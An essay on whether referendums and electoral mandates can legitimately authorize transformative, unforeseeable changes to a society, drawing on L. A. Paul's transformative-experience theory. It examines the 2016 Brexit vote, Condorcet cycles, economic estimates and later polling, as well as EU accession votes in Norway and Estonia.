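# Whether Referendums and Democratic Mandates Can Authorize Changes to a Whole Society That No One Can Foresee

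## What it would mean for a society to consent to a change it cannot foresee

In a referendum, voters answer a single question, such as whether to join a union of states or adopt a constitution. The law obliges the government to carry out the result of a binding referendum. After a consultative (or advisory) one, parliament and government are legally free to do something else, though they may lose the next election if they ignore a clear result. Elected representatives make most political decisions without a referendum. For the larger ones, they often claim a mandate, meaning the authority to carry out a policy because they won an election after promising it. A mandate is weaker evidence of what people want than a referendum result, because voters have to choose a party's whole programme and may dislike much of it.

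Voting on ordinary questions doesn't require much foresight. Voters who back a higher fuel duty know roughly what they are choosing, and if they come to hate it they can elect someone who will lower it. But a society that leaves a union, replaces its constitution or dissolves its state may not be able to know in advance what it is choosing, and living under the new arrangement may change what its members want. An AI transition, meaning the change to a society in which AI systems do most important work and make or shape most important decisions, could be another such case. Can a majority vote or an election victory make such a change permissible for everyone who has to live with it?

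### Paul's account of transformative experience

The philosopher L. A. Paul gave the most discussed account of this kind of ignorance in individuals in her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*. She calls an experience epistemically transformative when a person learns from it what the experience is like and could not have learned that without it. She calls it personally transformative when it changes the person's core preferences, goals or outlook. A fully transformative experience does both, and her main example is becoming a parent. Before a first child arrives, a person can read about broken nights and work out the cost of childcare, but cannot know what being attached to that child will be like. Afterwards, the person may rank work, sleep and friends differently.

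Villiger's (2024) review article *Transformative Experience*, which shares its title with Paul's book, shows how this undermines the standard picture of rational choice. On that picture, a person values each possible outcome of an option, multiplies each value by its probability, adds up the products and picks the option with the highest total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives the example of a $100 bet on a team with an even chance of winning. If a win brings in $105, the bet has an expected value of 0.5 × 105 − 0.5 × 100 = $2.50. Someone deciding whether to become a parent may have good probabilities, but they don't know how much living as a parent would be worth to them. Paul holds that people find such values by imagining themselves in the outcome, and that nobody can imagine a kind of life they have no acquaintance with. Even a known value would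 not settle the matter, because it would reflect the preferences of the childless person, who will have different preferences as a parent.

Many philosophers reply that a prospective parent can learn a good deal from other parents' testimony, or can imagine parenthood by building on the experience of looking after a much younger sibling. Paul answers that a person whose earlier experience was similar enough has already been transformed. This keeps the definition of a transformative experience intact, but means that fewer experiences fit it.

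Her own solution is that a person can rationally choose parenthood because she wants to discover what it is like and who she will become, whether it turns out well or badly. Villiger reports that this solution has won little support, partly because a wish to discover gives no guidance when both options are transformative. That is a real worry in politics, because the status quo, the arrangement that stays in force if a proposal fails, can change too.

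### From one person to an electorate

Peter Allen (2017), a political scientist, applied Paul's idea to politics in an article for *The Journal of Political Philosophy*. He begins his own summary of the argument with individuals. Someone thinking of standing for office can foresee being busy, but not how it will feel to vote on matters of life and death. A voter whose family has always supported the Labour Party may find that switching parties changes who she is. Allen then turns to whole electorates, borrowing the philosopher Eric Schliesser's phrase "collective transformative experiences", and gives Britain's 2016 vote to leave the European Union as his example. Epistemically, a country learns what such a process is like by going through it. Its identity in relation to the rest of the world also changes, which Allen cautiously calls "something akin to a personal transformation".

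A collective transformative choice is a transformative choice that a society makes or that someone makes for it, and it may change the electorate itself. Choices made for a society matter as much as those it makes itself. Allen points out that policymakers who deal with climate change make transformative decisions for their citizens and for themselves. His conclusion is modest. He thinks politicians deserve more flexibility and compassion, and that everyone else can admit uncertainty without embarrassment. That may be fair to politicians, but it overlooks citizens who had no wish to discover anything.

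Political Philosopher's blog post *Can We Make Rational Decisions to Transition to Justice?* applies the idea to a simpler case, in which the citizens of an autocracy are deciding whether to become a democracy. If they have never lived in one, then by Paul's reasoning they cannot know whether they will value it, and so cannot rationally choose it. The post considers three ways to avoid this odd result. People may already have made decisions democratically at home or with their neighbours. They may also think they owe democracy to one another because it promotes human rights, a reason that does not depend on what living in a democracy is like. Or they can look at how countries that started from a similar position fared.

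The comparison with other countries looks the most useful for a real campaign, because anyone can check it. But the philosopher Sarah Moss identified a weakness in this kind of reasoning when individuals use it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains her view, a person who hears that half of all people liked an experience knows her own chance is one half only if she can rule out belonging to some exceptional group. Similarly, if ten of twelve similar countries prospered after a change, their record is reassuring for a thirteenth only if that country is not unusual in some way that matters, and its voters may not know before the change which ways matter. If no country has yet made the change, this comparison is not available at all.

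The analogy is also complicated by the fact that a society has millions of points of view before and after a change, whereas a parent has only one at each stage. Burns, in *The Curious Case of Collective Experience*, observes that people readily say Spain celebrated winning a football tournament, but that it is quite hard to explain what this means without reducing it to the experiences of individual Spaniards. This difficulty does not defeat the analogy, since a society can hold a referendum without having a group mind. But Paul's argument depends heavily on how an outcome feels, and much of what voters care about (wages, borders, who makes the law) is not a feeling.

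"Awareness growth" better describes a society's ignorance. Villiger notes that some decision theorists use this term for what happens when the list of possible outcomes gets longer, and that they treat Paul's puzzle as one instance of it. The concept applies readily to electorates, because voters may put careful probabilities on five outcomes and then experience a sixth they had not considered.

Paul's solution works less well for a society than for one person. Farbod Akhlaghi, a philosopher writing about how to treat friends and partners who face transformative choices, defends a moral right to decide for oneself to discover who one will become, and a duty on others not to interfere. *Is There a Right to Revelatory Autonomy?* examines this claim. Even if the right holds between friends, no referendum can respect it for everyone when voters disagree. Passing the proposal changes the lives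 of people who wanted to stay as they were, while rejecting it prevents others from discovering who they would have become.

A society's membership also changes as people die, come of age, arrive and leave, and the decision may alter who counts as a member, as when a region secedes. Suppose 100 people vote 52 to 48 for a change. Over the next generation, 30 of them die, 10 from the winning side and 20 from the losing side. Thirty people who grew up under the new arrangement replace them, and 24 of these approve of it. Support is now 66 to 34, even though no one has changed their mind.

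So later approval calls for caution, even where people do change. In *The Transformative Experience*, Paul imagines someone who has one chance to become a vampire, and whose friends and relatives have all done it already and think it is fabulous. Their enthusiasm is sincere, but they now have the tastes of vampires. Citizens who are glad of their country's past decision are in a somewhat similar position.

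The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has proposed that a person facing a transformative choice should weigh the preferences of her past, present and future selves, much as a society weighs those of its citizens. Paul objects that this treats one's own future self as a third party. The objection does not apply to a society, because many of its future citizens really are third parties. But this also means that today's voters are deciding for other people as well as themselves.

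A vote can also change a society before any of its consequences arrive. Chang (2015), in *Transformative Choices*, points out that the act of choosing sometimes transforms the chooser, as when a plastic surgeon becomes someone else by deciding to give up her wealth and volunteer in a war zone. A referendum campaign could do the same if it leaves people in camps that did not exist when it began. The proposal's supporters would then remain changed even if they lost the vote.

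### Consent, authorization, legitimacy and correctness

People use "the voters agreed to it" to mean several different things. Consent is a person's own agreement, which makes permissible something that would otherwise wrong that person. Authorization is a decision by a recognised procedure that gives someone the right to act, whether or not everyone it binds has agreed. A government or a decision is legitimate when there is a right to enforce what it requires. Whether the decision was correct is a separate question.

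A surgeon who removes a patient's gall bladder without her consent wrongs her, however skilled he is. The hospital's board can authorize him to use the operating theatre, but even a unanimous vote cannot replace her consent. She also has to know what she is agreeing to. If he tells her he is removing a mole, her signature does not authorize him to remove her gall bladder. If she agrees after an honest account of the risks and the gall bladder turns out to be healthy, the operation was a mistake, but he did not wrong her by performing it.

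Parliament can raise income tax by a narrow majority without getting each taxpayer's consent. A taxpayer who campaigned against the rise still owes the money. Philosophers disagree about why the outvoted are bound, but few think it is because they secretly consented. Parliament's vote authorizes the tax. The revenue office then normally has the right to collect it, which makes the tax legitimate, and it keeps that right even if the tax raises less than the minister forecast. But a tax can be authorized without being clearly legitimate. If half the people who pay it have no vote, parliament may follow its own rules exactly and still leave the right to enforce the tax in doubt.

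A collective transformative choice can affect a person's life as deeply as surgery, but societies make such choices by the same procedure they use to set taxes. Much of the disagreement about these votes depends on whether people find it more natural to compare them to surgery or to taxation.

### The argument that no electorate can consent

Someone who thinks of surgery will be drawn to the following argument.

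1. Valid consent requires understanding what one is agreeing to.
2. No one understands a transformative outcome beforehand.
3. So no electorate can consent to a transformative outcome.

The conclusion also depends on the assumption that an electorate can consent only through the consent of its members. This seems right, given the definition of consent as a person's own agreement. Anyone who denies it needs to explain how a group can agree to something that its members have not agreed to.

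The idea that consent requires understanding has plenty of intuitive support in politics as well as medicine. Within a week of the British vote, an essay on Verfassungsblog (2016), a site about constitutional law, asked whether people can take part in a collective decision at all "if you don't know what the decision is about". The essay focused on poor education, biased information, and citizens too ill or too poor to exercise their political liberties, all problems a state can do something about. Claus Offe, a political sociologist, similarly wants bodies of people chosen by lot to deliberate and so help form the popular will, whereas a referendum expresses a will already formed. Better schools and longer deliberation would surely improve many votes, but they cannot supply the knowledge voters lack about a transformative outcome, because nobody has it.

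The argument is weakest in its use of the word "understand". If understanding a decision means knowing what life after it will be like, then a patient facing her first major operation could not consent either. If it means knowing what sort of act is on offer and what its main risks are, then voters often can understand, at least roughly. Chang thinks that experiences which are unknowable in Paul's strict sense are very rare. Villiger also cites a meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli, in which people forecast their own feelings about transformative outcomes no worse than their feelings about familiar ones. This evidence about individuals' feelings does not show that electorates can foresee institutions, but it is a reason for caution about asserting the second premise without exceptions.

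So the argument is strongest in a narrower range of cases than it first appears to cover. A patient has something to agree to when her surgeon lists bleeding and infection as risks, but much less if he says only that something large will happen, perhaps something no doctor has thought of. Voters are in the latter position when neither campaigners nor experts anticipated the outcomes that end up mattering most. How often that happens is an empirical question, and the answer may differ a great deal between, for example, joining a union that other countries have already joined and building something for the first time.

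Defenders of such votes have three replies. A vote can authorize a decision without amounting to consent. People can agree to a procedure, or to running a risk, without knowing the outcome. And a society can ratify the outcome later, once its members have lived with it.

Real decisions put these replies under different kinds of pressure, and four questions bring out which:

1. What could voters know when they voted, and what was on nobody's list?
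2. Did the decision change the electorate, either in what its members valued or in who its members were?
3. Could the society undo the decision, and at what cost?
4. Whom did it bind without their agreement, counting those who lost the vote, those who had no vote and those not yet born?

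## The British vote of 2016 to leave the European Union

The European Union (EU) had 28 member states in 2016, and its shared institutions make laws that bind every member. Britain joined its predecessor in 1973, and British voters chose to stay in two years later. On 23 June 2016 they voted again, on whether to "remain a member of the European Union or leave the European Union" (ballot wording from ElectionGuide's *United Kingdom*). Leave won by 17,410,742 votes to 16,141,241, or 51.9% to 48.1% according to European Sources Online's *The EU Referendum, 23 June 2016* (2016). The Electoral Commission's *National turnout for the EU Referendum is announced* (2016) put turnout at 72.2% of 46.5 million eligible voters, so about 37% of the electorate voted for Leave and 35% for Remain.

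### Who could vote, and on what

*The European Union Referendum Bill*, a fact sheet by the Conservative member of parliament Caroline Spelman, lists the eligible voters as British, Irish and Commonwealth citizens of voting age who lived in the UK, and UK nationals who had lived abroad for less than 15 years. The rules excluded most of the roughly three million citizens of other EU countries who lived in Britain, though few people had more at stake. They also excluded Britons who had moved to Spain or France more than 15 years earlier and whose right to live there depended on British membership. Parliament has since abolished the 15-year limit.

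The House of Lords amended the EU Referendum Bill in 2015 to let 16- and 17-year-olds vote. The Electoral Reform Society's *Debate briefing for HoC consideration of HoL amendments of EU Referendum Bill* (2015) gave MPs the case for keeping the change, but they removed it. Someone aged 16 at the referendum was 19 or 20 when Britain left. One defence of the voting rules is that they were close to those for general elections, so it was hard to accuse the government of choosing voters to suit itself.

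A more serious difficulty is that "Leave" did not specify what relationship Britain would then have with the EU. Norway is outside the EU but inside its single market, where goods, services, capital and workers move freely under common rules that Norway must follow but cannot vote on. Turkey has a customs union with the EU for industrial goods, so the two charge each other no tariffs on those goods and apply the same tariffs to imports from elsewhere. Canada had negotiated a free-trade agreement with the EU. Britain could also leave with no agreement and trade on the World Trade Organization's basic terms. All of these counted as leaving, but they would have changed Britain in quite different ways, especially in who could come to live there. Remain was not fully specified either, because the EU would have kept changing, but voters had lived with membership for 43 years.

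### How an advisory result became a mandate

Parliament ordered the referendum in an Act of 2015 without specifying what should follow from either result. In 2011, by contrast, it had passed a new voting system for general elections and obliged the minister to bring it into force if voters approved. Some ministers described the 2016 vote as advisory and others as decisive.

Theresa May, who became prime minister after David Cameron resigned over the result, planned to use the government's own authority to notify the EU of Britain's withdrawal. Two citizens, Gina Miller and Deir Dos Santos, challenged her in court. As the UK Supreme Court's *Press Summary* (2017) explains, the judges ruled by eight to three that ministers needed an Act of Parliament, because leaving would cut off a source of domestic law and remove rights that people in the UK already had. Lord Reed, dissenting, thought that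 Parliament had given effect to EU law only for as long as Britain was a member, and so had not restricted the government's power to end the membership. In the full judgment, the court described the referendum's force as "political rather than legal" until Parliament acted on it.

Parliament passed a very short Act, and May gave notice in March 2017. Many MPs who had campaigned for Remain voted for the Act, treating as binding a result that they were legally free to ignore. Strictly, Parliament authorized the withdrawal, and the referendum gave MPs a political reason to do so. The judges had assumed, at the parties' request, that the notice was irrevocable, but the EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2018 that Britain could revoke it and remain a member without anyone's permission, at any time until it left.

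But neither the referendum nor the Act settled what relationship Britain should have with the EU after leaving. May called an election for June 2017, asked voters to strengthen her position in the negotiations, and lost her majority. The Conservatives and Labour had both promised to respect the referendum, and together they won more than 80% of the vote. That looks like a mandate for leaving, but hardly for any particular way of leaving, since the Conservatives promised to take Britain out of the single market and Labour promised to retain its benefits.

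May negotiated a withdrawal agreement, and the House of Commons rejected it by 432 votes to 202 in January 2019, by 391 to 242 on 12 March and by 344 to 286 on 29 March. Her opponents included MPs who wanted a cleaner break and MPs who wanted to stay in the EU. MPs also took control of the timetable and held indicative votes to find out what they would support. On 27 March they voted on eight options, and none won a majority. Leaving without a deal lost by 400 votes to 160. On 1 April they voted on four options, and again none passed. A customs union failed by three votes, 276 to 273, and another referendum failed by 292 to 280.

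Boris Johnson replaced May in July, renegotiated the agreement, and won 365 of the 650 seats in the election of December 2019 on a promise to "get Brexit done". His party won 43.6% of the vote, while parties that wanted another referendum or wanted to cancel Brexit won slightly more than half between them. Under British rules Johnson was entitled to proceed, though many people were also voting for or against the Labour leader, Jeremy Corbyn. Britain left on 31 January 2020. The government finished negotiating the trade agreement, which decided what leaving would mean for most businesses, on 24 December 2020. The Commons approved it in one day, and voters had no say on its terms.

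### How each of three options can lose to another

Parliament could have deadlocked in 2019 even if all its members had been reasonable, though some of them probably were stubborn or incompetent. Suppose that 100 voters rank three options as follows.

| Group | Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | Remain | Negotiated deal | No deal |
| B | 35 | Negotiated deal | No deal | Remain |
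| C | 25 | No deal | Remain | Negotiated deal |

Each group's preferences are coherent. Group C, for instance, wants a clean break but thinks that following EU rules without a vote on them would be worse than staying in. If voters compare the options in pairs, Remain beats the deal by 65 to 35, because groups A and C prefer it. The deal beats no deal by 75 to 25, with the support of A and B, and no deal beats Remain by 60 to 40, with the support of B and C. Whichever option the government picks, a majority would rather have a different one. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century.

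A ballot with only "Remain" and "Leave" on it does not record any of this. The same voters with the same opinions can produce different results, depending on what they think Leave means. If groups B and C each expect their own kind of exit, Leave wins by 60 to 40. If the government announces before the vote that Leave means the negotiated deal, group C switches and Remain wins by 65 to 35. If it announces that Leave means no deal, Leave wins by 60 to 40, although 75 of the 100 voters would prefer the deal.

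A series of votes afterwards does not solve the problem either, because whoever sets the order of the votes can pick the winner. If voters first choose between the two kinds of exit, the deal wins and then loses to Remain. If they first choose between Remain and the deal, Remain wins and then loses to no deal. If they first choose between Remain and no deal, no deal wins and then loses to the deal.

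The numbers are invented, so they are not evidence that British voters had these preferences. The indicative votes are not evidence of a cycle either, because MPs voted on each option separately rather than comparing them in pairs, and some voted tactically or abstained. But the example shows why "the people voted Leave" could be true in 2019 and still not give parliament an instruction it could follow.

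### What economists forecast

Before the vote, economists published forecasts of the damage Brexit would do to the economy. People who regret the result often describe it as a leap in the dark, but for the economy, at least, that is mostly wrong. *The Economic Impact of Brexit* (Bloom, Bunn and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed comparison of those forecasts with what happened. It estimates that by 2025 Brexit had reduced Britain's gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything the country produces) by 6% to 8% compared with what it would otherwise have been. It is a working paper for the American National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) and has not been peer reviewed.

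Nobody can observe a Britain that stayed in the EU, so the researchers estimated its performance in two ways. The first compares Britain with 33 other countries: the 27 remaining EU members plus the United States, Canada, Japan, Iceland, Norway and Switzerland. A statistical method called synthetic control takes a weighted average of those countries, with weights chosen so that the average closely tracks Britain before the referendum. The gap between the two after the referendum is the estimated effect. Because the result depends on the weights, the researchers also tried four simpler weightings, such as weighting countries by their trade with Britain. The five gaps ranged from 6% to 10% of GDP per person and averaged 8%.

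The other method compares British firms with each other. Each firm gets a score between 0 and 1 for its exposure to the EU before the referendum, which averages six measures, including its exports to the EU, its EU workers and its EU owners. Bloom and his co-authors then fit this equation to data on about 7,000 firms:

growth = β × (exposure × after the referendum) + firm effect + year effect + error

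The firm effect accounts for permanent differences between firms, and the year effect accounts for changes that affected all firms in the same year. The coefficient β then measures how much more growth slowed in exposed firms than in unexposed ones. For investment, β was about −17 percentage points. The average exposure was 0.1, so the average firm's investment grew about 1.7 points a year more slowly than it would have with no exposure. Over seven years, that adds up to roughly 12%. Combining similar estimates for investment, employment and productivity gives a 6% fall in GDP.

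Both methods have weaknesses, but different ones. The country comparison would attribute to Brexit the effects of anything else that hurt Britain unusually badly, such as the Covid-19 pandemic. The firm comparison can control for each firm's losses from Covid, but it assumes that firms with no direct exposure to the EU lost nothing from Brexit, so it probably misses part of the damage. It could also overstate the damage, because the exposed firms had been growing unusually fast before 2016 and might have slowed down anyway.

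Forecasts from May and June 2016 put the long-run loss at about 4% on average. The estimated loss was 4% to 6% after five years, and it kept growing after that. In the revised version of the paper, Bloom and colleagues keep the 6% to 8% estimate and narrow the estimated fall in investment from 12–18% to 12–13%. They describe the forecasts as relatively accurate in the short to medium term but too low over a decade, which they suspect is partly because forecasters left out the cost of prolonged uncertainty. NBER's *Measuring Brexit's Economic Toll on the United Kingdom* (2026) reports that 55% of firms ranked Brexit among their three main sources of uncertainty in 2019, up from nearly 40% just after the referendum.

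In *What the NBER gets wrong on the 'Economic Impact of Brexit'*, the economist Julian Jessop says he thinks the 8% figure is far too high. Britain's economy grew by about 12% after 2016, more than those of Germany, France, Italy and Japan. Another 8% would have put Britain far ahead of all its large European neighbours, which he finds unlikely. He also finds the imaginary Britain a strange mixture, because the United States makes up 61% of it, followed by Estonia and Greece, while Germany and France are missing. In his own comparison of GDP per person, Britain did slightly worse than France and slightly better than Germany.

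Jessop's objection to the weight given to the United States is a good one, because cheap energy, heavy government spending and an AI boom all helped the American economy for reasons unrelated to Brexit. But it counts mainly against the 8% figure. The weighting that favours large, nearby European economies still gives 6%, as does the comparison between firms, which does not involve the United States. The Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's official forecaster, assumes that Brexit will lower productivity by 4% in the long run. It bases this on trade ending up 15% lower, an assumption Jessop also considers too pessimistic. The serious estimates therefore range from a small loss to about 8%. Even Jessop accepts that it would be odd to claim Brexit had no negative effect.

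### What voters could not have known

For the question of consent, when the economic estimates were available matters more than the estimates themselves. Voters had access to a roughly correct forecast before the referendum, and many Leave voters did not believe it. *Ten years after the Brexit referendum* (Kellner 2026) cites research by NatCen, a social research institute, which found that 57% of Leave voters in 2017 still expected the economy to improve and immigration to fall. Because these voters rejected a warning that proved roughly correct, their position differs from that of people whom nobody could have warned.

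Some people foresaw problems with the Irish border, but the campaign in England gave the issue little attention. Before the vote, two former prime ministers, John Major and Tony Blair, travelled to Northern Ireland to warn that Brexit could unsettle the border with the Republic of Ireland. After the vote, the border took up much of the negotiations, which lasted far longer than most people had expected.

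No campaigner in 2016 could have foreseen the pandemic that arrived within weeks of Britain's departure, Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, or the record levels of net migration after Britain had left. These events changed the value of leaving and made its effects hard to identify. In *10 years on* (2026), a survey by the research group More in Common, 54% of respondents named the pandemic and 34% named Brexit when asked what had gone wrong for the British economy over the decade.

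There is less evidence that the experience changed what people care about. King's College London's *The Brexit vote 10 years on* (2026) reports an Ipsos survey of 2,245 adults that repeated questions from 2016. Before the referendum, 55% preferred full control over immigration to a closer relationship with the EU, and ten years later 52% did. The share who would accept free movement in return for access to the single market rose from 42% to 53%. People seem to have revised their view of the drawbacks of control, but to want it about as much as before. "We was promised that the borders would be shut," a Leave voter in Great Yarmouth told More in Common. Her disappointment implies that she still wants what she wanted in 2016. Allen used Brexit as his example of a collective transformative experience, but so far there is little evidence that it transformed people's values.

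### What Britons wanted ten years later

Polls for the tenth anniversary of the referendum all found that more people would rejoin than stay out. YouGov's *What do Britons think of Brexit, 10 years since the referendum?* reported that 57% thought the vote to leave was wrong and 55% wanted to rejoin. In an Ipsos poll of 1,137 adults, covered in News Times' *New referendum would flip Brexit result 10 years on, poll finds* (2026), 52% favoured rejoining and 33% favoured staying out. More in Common, which offered respondents the option of not voting, found 48% and 28%. The two polls are closer when only people who picked a side are counted, with 61% for rejoining in the Ipsos poll and 63% in More in Common's.

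Support for rejoining the EU is much weaker once pollsters mention terms. Before 2016 Britain had opt-outs from the euro and from the Schengen area, within which travellers cross borders without passport checks. In July 2025 YouGov found 54% in favour of rejoining and 32% against when it mentioned no terms. When it said that Britain might have to give up its opt-outs, 36% were in favour and 45% against, as Kellner reports. Even among Remain voters, support was only 59%. YouGov's *Majorities in all three countries believe Britain was wrong* (2026) reports that, of England, Wales and Scotland, only Scotland has a public that would rejoin on those terms. More in Common found similar resistance to the jurisdiction of the EU's Court of Justice, which 41% called an unacceptable condition and 28% an acceptable one.

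Proposals for smaller changes have the same problem. Walker's *We want to rejoin* (*New Statesman*, 2026) notes that support falls from 55% for rejoining to 50% for a single market or a customs union, though that would be a smaller step. A "closer relationship" that involves none of these gets 59%. He concludes that support rises only as the terms get vaguer. The 59% may partly reflect how little such a relationship would require of anyone, but it is hard to explain the 50% that way.

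"Rejoin" in 2026 is much like "Leave" in 2016. It wins easily as long as each supporter can picture their preferred version. Rejoining is also harder than leaving, because Britain could leave on its own decision but would need every member state's agreement to return. Nobody can know the terms until the negotiations are over.

### Changed minds and a changed electorate

A poll in 2026 also samples a different population from the one that voted in 2016. In *An anti-Brexit majority of eight million*, Kellner tries to separate the effects of deaths, new voters and changed minds. He is a former president of YouGov and favours closer ties with the EU, but he states his assumptions clearly enough for anyone to check.

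He begins with 17.4 million Leave votes and 16.1 million Remain votes. More than six million Britons had died between the referendum and the time he wrote. He assumes that five million of them had voted, and that they split as voters over 65 did, by 64% to 36% for Leave. Removing their 3.2 million Leave votes and 1.8 million Remain votes leaves the surviving voters about evenly divided. Six million people had meanwhile reached voting age. He assumes that half of them would vote, and that they would favour the EU by five to one, which adds 2.5 million votes for the EU and 0.5 million against. On these assumptions, a Leave majority of 1.3 million becomes a pro-EU majority of 2.1 million even if none of the surviving voters changed their minds.

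He then adds the people who did change their minds. According to YouGov, 29% of Leave voters, about 4.1 million people, would now rejoin, and 8% of Remain voters, about 1.1 million, would now stay out. His final count is 19.8 million for rejoining and 11.7 million against.

The margin has therefore moved by 9.4 million votes. Changed minds account for 6 million of these, or nearly two thirds, and turnover accounts for the other 3.4 million, which would have been enough to reverse the result by itself. The estimate is rough because it leaves out people who didn't vote in 2016 but would now, as well as people who have gained citizenship since, and because it depends on how many young people would vote. If two million of them voted instead of three million, again splitting about five to one, turnover alone would still have produced a pro-EU majority of about 1.4 million.

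Turnover in the electorate reduced support for leaving the EU, and growing up outside it did not reconcile young people to the decision. More in Common found that only 6% of those who were too young to vote in 2016 would choose to stay out, while 54% would rejoin. This doesn't show that living outside the EU caused their views, because young adults already voted heavily for Remain in 2016.

### Whether regret shows that the authority was lacking

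Regretting the result is not a good reason to conclude that the government never had the authority to carry it out, though many people who regret it are tempted to do so. Voters often come to regret a government they elected, and nobody supposes that its laws were therefore never binding. A decision can be a mistake even when the people who made it had the right to make it, as with the needless gall bladder operation.

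Many people disappointed with Brexit do not think leaving was a mistake in principle. More in Common found that 46% of Britons thought Brexit could have worked but politicians had handled it badly, while 35% thought it was never going to work. People in the first group may feel let down by Johnson or May and still believe the voters were right to instruct them to leave.

The better case against the vote's authority rests on facts that were already true on the day, so it would be just as strong if the economy had boomed afterwards. Many of the people most directly affected could not vote. Voters chose between a familiar arrangement and "leave", which could mean any of several unfamiliar ones. MPs then treated the advisory result as an order, though they had never had to consider whether a bare majority should be enough, as they might have for a binding vote. Offe would also object that voters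 had no setting in which to work out together which kind of exit they would accept.

These complaints are not equally serious. Excluding most EU residents is awkward in a vote about their own status, but general elections exclude them too, and those elections also decide who may stay in the country. The ballot's failure to specify a form of exit seems to me the most serious complaint, because a government could have avoided it fairly easily by committing beforehand to one form or promising a second referendum on the terms it negotiated. Even a ranked ballot would not have produced a clear winner in the example above, but it would have let everyone see that no option had clear support.

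Public doubts about the decision to call the referendum have grown. According to King's College London, 66% of Britons thought in 2016 that Cameron was right to call it, and 43% thought so in 2026. This decline bears more directly on the vote's authority than regret over the outcome does, but it also reflects that regret, since people who dislike a result tend to find fault with the procedure. Adam, a Manchester physiotherapist who was too young to vote in 2016, is among those with the most reason to complain. He told More in Common that his age group's opinion "wasn't valid when it came to the original vote".

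### The reply that voters chose who should decide

Defenders of the referendum can accept nearly all of this and still consider it irrelevant. In their view, Leave voters chose to have Britain's laws made from then on by a parliament that British voters can remove. They were choosing who would decide rather than a particular outcome, so they did not need to predict one. A person can understand that choice without knowing what trade or immigration policy will look like in ten years, just as a company's founder can knowingly hand over its management without foreseeing every decision the new manager will make.

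This is a strong reply, and it fits much of the evidence. It explains why "Leave" could omit a destination, since parliament would choose one. It also matches the reasons people give. YouGov's *In their own words* (2026), for which an AI tool interviewed respondents, found that sovereignty was by far the most common reason for thinking the vote to leave was right. When More in Common asked about the effects of Brexit in a range of areas, opinion was positive on balance only about Britain's ability to set its own rules. A voter who wanted British politicians to decide got what she voted for, even if they then decided badly.

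Some Leave voters were choosing more than who would make decisions. In More in Common's focus groups, the two most common reasons people gave for their vote were control over migration and more money for the National Health Service. Control over migration is partly about who decides, but most of these voters also expected migration to fall. The promise of health funding was about an outcome, so saying afterwards that people who relied on it had chosen only a decision-maker misdescribes their vote.

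Parliament also had more of this power in 2016 than the reply suggests. EU law bound Britain because of an Act that parliament had passed in 1972 and could repeal, as the UK Supreme Court noted. Leaving meant that parliament would use its power to decide many matters it had chosen to leave to joint decision with other countries, which is a real change in who decides from day to day. Leaving also took from each citizen the right to live and work in 27 other countries, whether or not parliament ever passed another law. "That option was taken away," said Sam, a graphic designer who had been too young to vote. No British decision-maker can restore that right without the agreement of those countries.

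The reply shows at most that the vote authorized a change of decision-maker, not that everyone agreed to it, because 16.1 million people voted Remain. That may be enough to defend leaving itself. It cannot show that voters backed the trade agreement of 2020, but on this view it doesn't need to, because the agreement was parliament's responsibility and voters could punish the government for it later, as they did at the election of 2024.

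The reply is least convincing in Scotland. Only 38% of Scottish voters backed Leave, and the UK Supreme Court held unanimously that the Scottish Parliament had no veto. The claim that the people had chosen who should decide assumes that "the people" were the British as a whole. Many Scots would have disputed that assumption, having voted less than two years earlier on whether to become a separate country.

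## Votes on joining the European Union and on its treaties

Voters who decide on joining the EU usually know much more about what they are choosing than British voters did in 2016. Their government has normally negotiated an accession treaty, so they can read the terms, and they can look at countries that have been members for years. In 2016 there were no agreed terms for leaving, and the only territory that had voted to leave was Greenland, an island of about 50,000 people who lived mainly from fishing. If ignorance of the outcome undermines a vote, it should undermine accession votes much less.

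### Norway and Estonia

In September 1972, Norwegians rejected a treaty to join the EU's predecessor, which their government had already signed, by 53.5% to 46.5%. They rejected a second accession treaty in November 1994, by 52.2% to 47.8%. In 1972 they could observe only the six founding members. By 1994 they had seen Denmark's 21 years of membership, and Finns and Swedes had voted to join in the preceding weeks. The No vote was still only 1.3 percentage points lower than in 1972.

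Other things changed between the two votes, so the neighbours' example may have won over some Norwegians while oil wealth put off others. But there are also good reasons the example might not have counted for much. Two Norwegians could agree on how Denmark had fared and disagree about whether the result was worth having, if one cared about exports and the other about who set the fishing quotas. Denmark was also a doubtful guide for Norway, which had a great deal of oil, a huge fishing zone and heavily subsidised farms in the far north. Moss raised the same difficulty about individuals, who can rely on other people's experience only if they are not exceptional themselves.

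Estonians approved EU membership in September 2003 by 66.8% to 33.2%, on a turnout of 64%. Other countries' experience of membership was a weaker guide for Estonia than it had been for Norway, because no former Soviet republic had yet joined. Ireland, Spain, Portugal and Greece had all joined as relatively poor countries, but none of them had spent the previous decade replacing a planned economy. But Estonians had been independent for only twelve years, and many compared the EU with life under Moscow, which they remembered well. The electorate left out more than a tenth of the country's residents, most of them Russian speakers without Estonian citizenship.

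Existing members' experience is most reliable as a guide to how the EU's institutions work, such as what its courts can order a government to do. It is less reliable for judging how much a particular newcomer will gain, and almost no help in predicting what the EU will later become. When Estonia joined, it agreed to adopt the euro once it qualified. It adopted the currency in 2011, and a year later its parliament ratified a permanent rescue fund for euro countries in financial trouble. This made Estonian taxpayers liable for loans to countries where wages were higher than their own. Voters in 2003 could not have learned about this fund even by studying Spain or Ireland carefully, because it did not yet exist.

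### What the British approved in 1975

Parliament took Britain into the European Communities in 1973 without a referendum. Harold Wilson's government then renegotiated some of the terms and asked voters in June 1975 whether Britain should stay in "the European Community (the Common Market)". On a turnout of about 64%, 67.2% said Yes. These voters were better placed than most to judge membership, because they had already lived under it for more than two years.

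But the arrangement they approved kept changing. The Single European Act of 1986, a treaty despite its name, let member governments pass much of the law for the single market by majority vote instead of unanimously. The Maastricht Treaty of 1992 turned the Communities into the European Union, with its own citizenship and a plan for a single currency, though Britain secured the right not to adopt the currency. Three more treaties followed, and membership rose from nine countries to 28. Parliament approved each treaty, and no British government held a referendum on any of them.

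There is a reasonable case that the Yes vote of 1975 covered these additions. The founding treaty already referred to an "ever closer union" and included a procedure for its own amendment. The No campaign's official leaflet, which went to every household, warned that the Community would merge Britain by stages with its neighbours into a single nation. Voters therefore had notice that the arrangement might grow, which makes it hard for them to object that they agreed only to its 1975 form.

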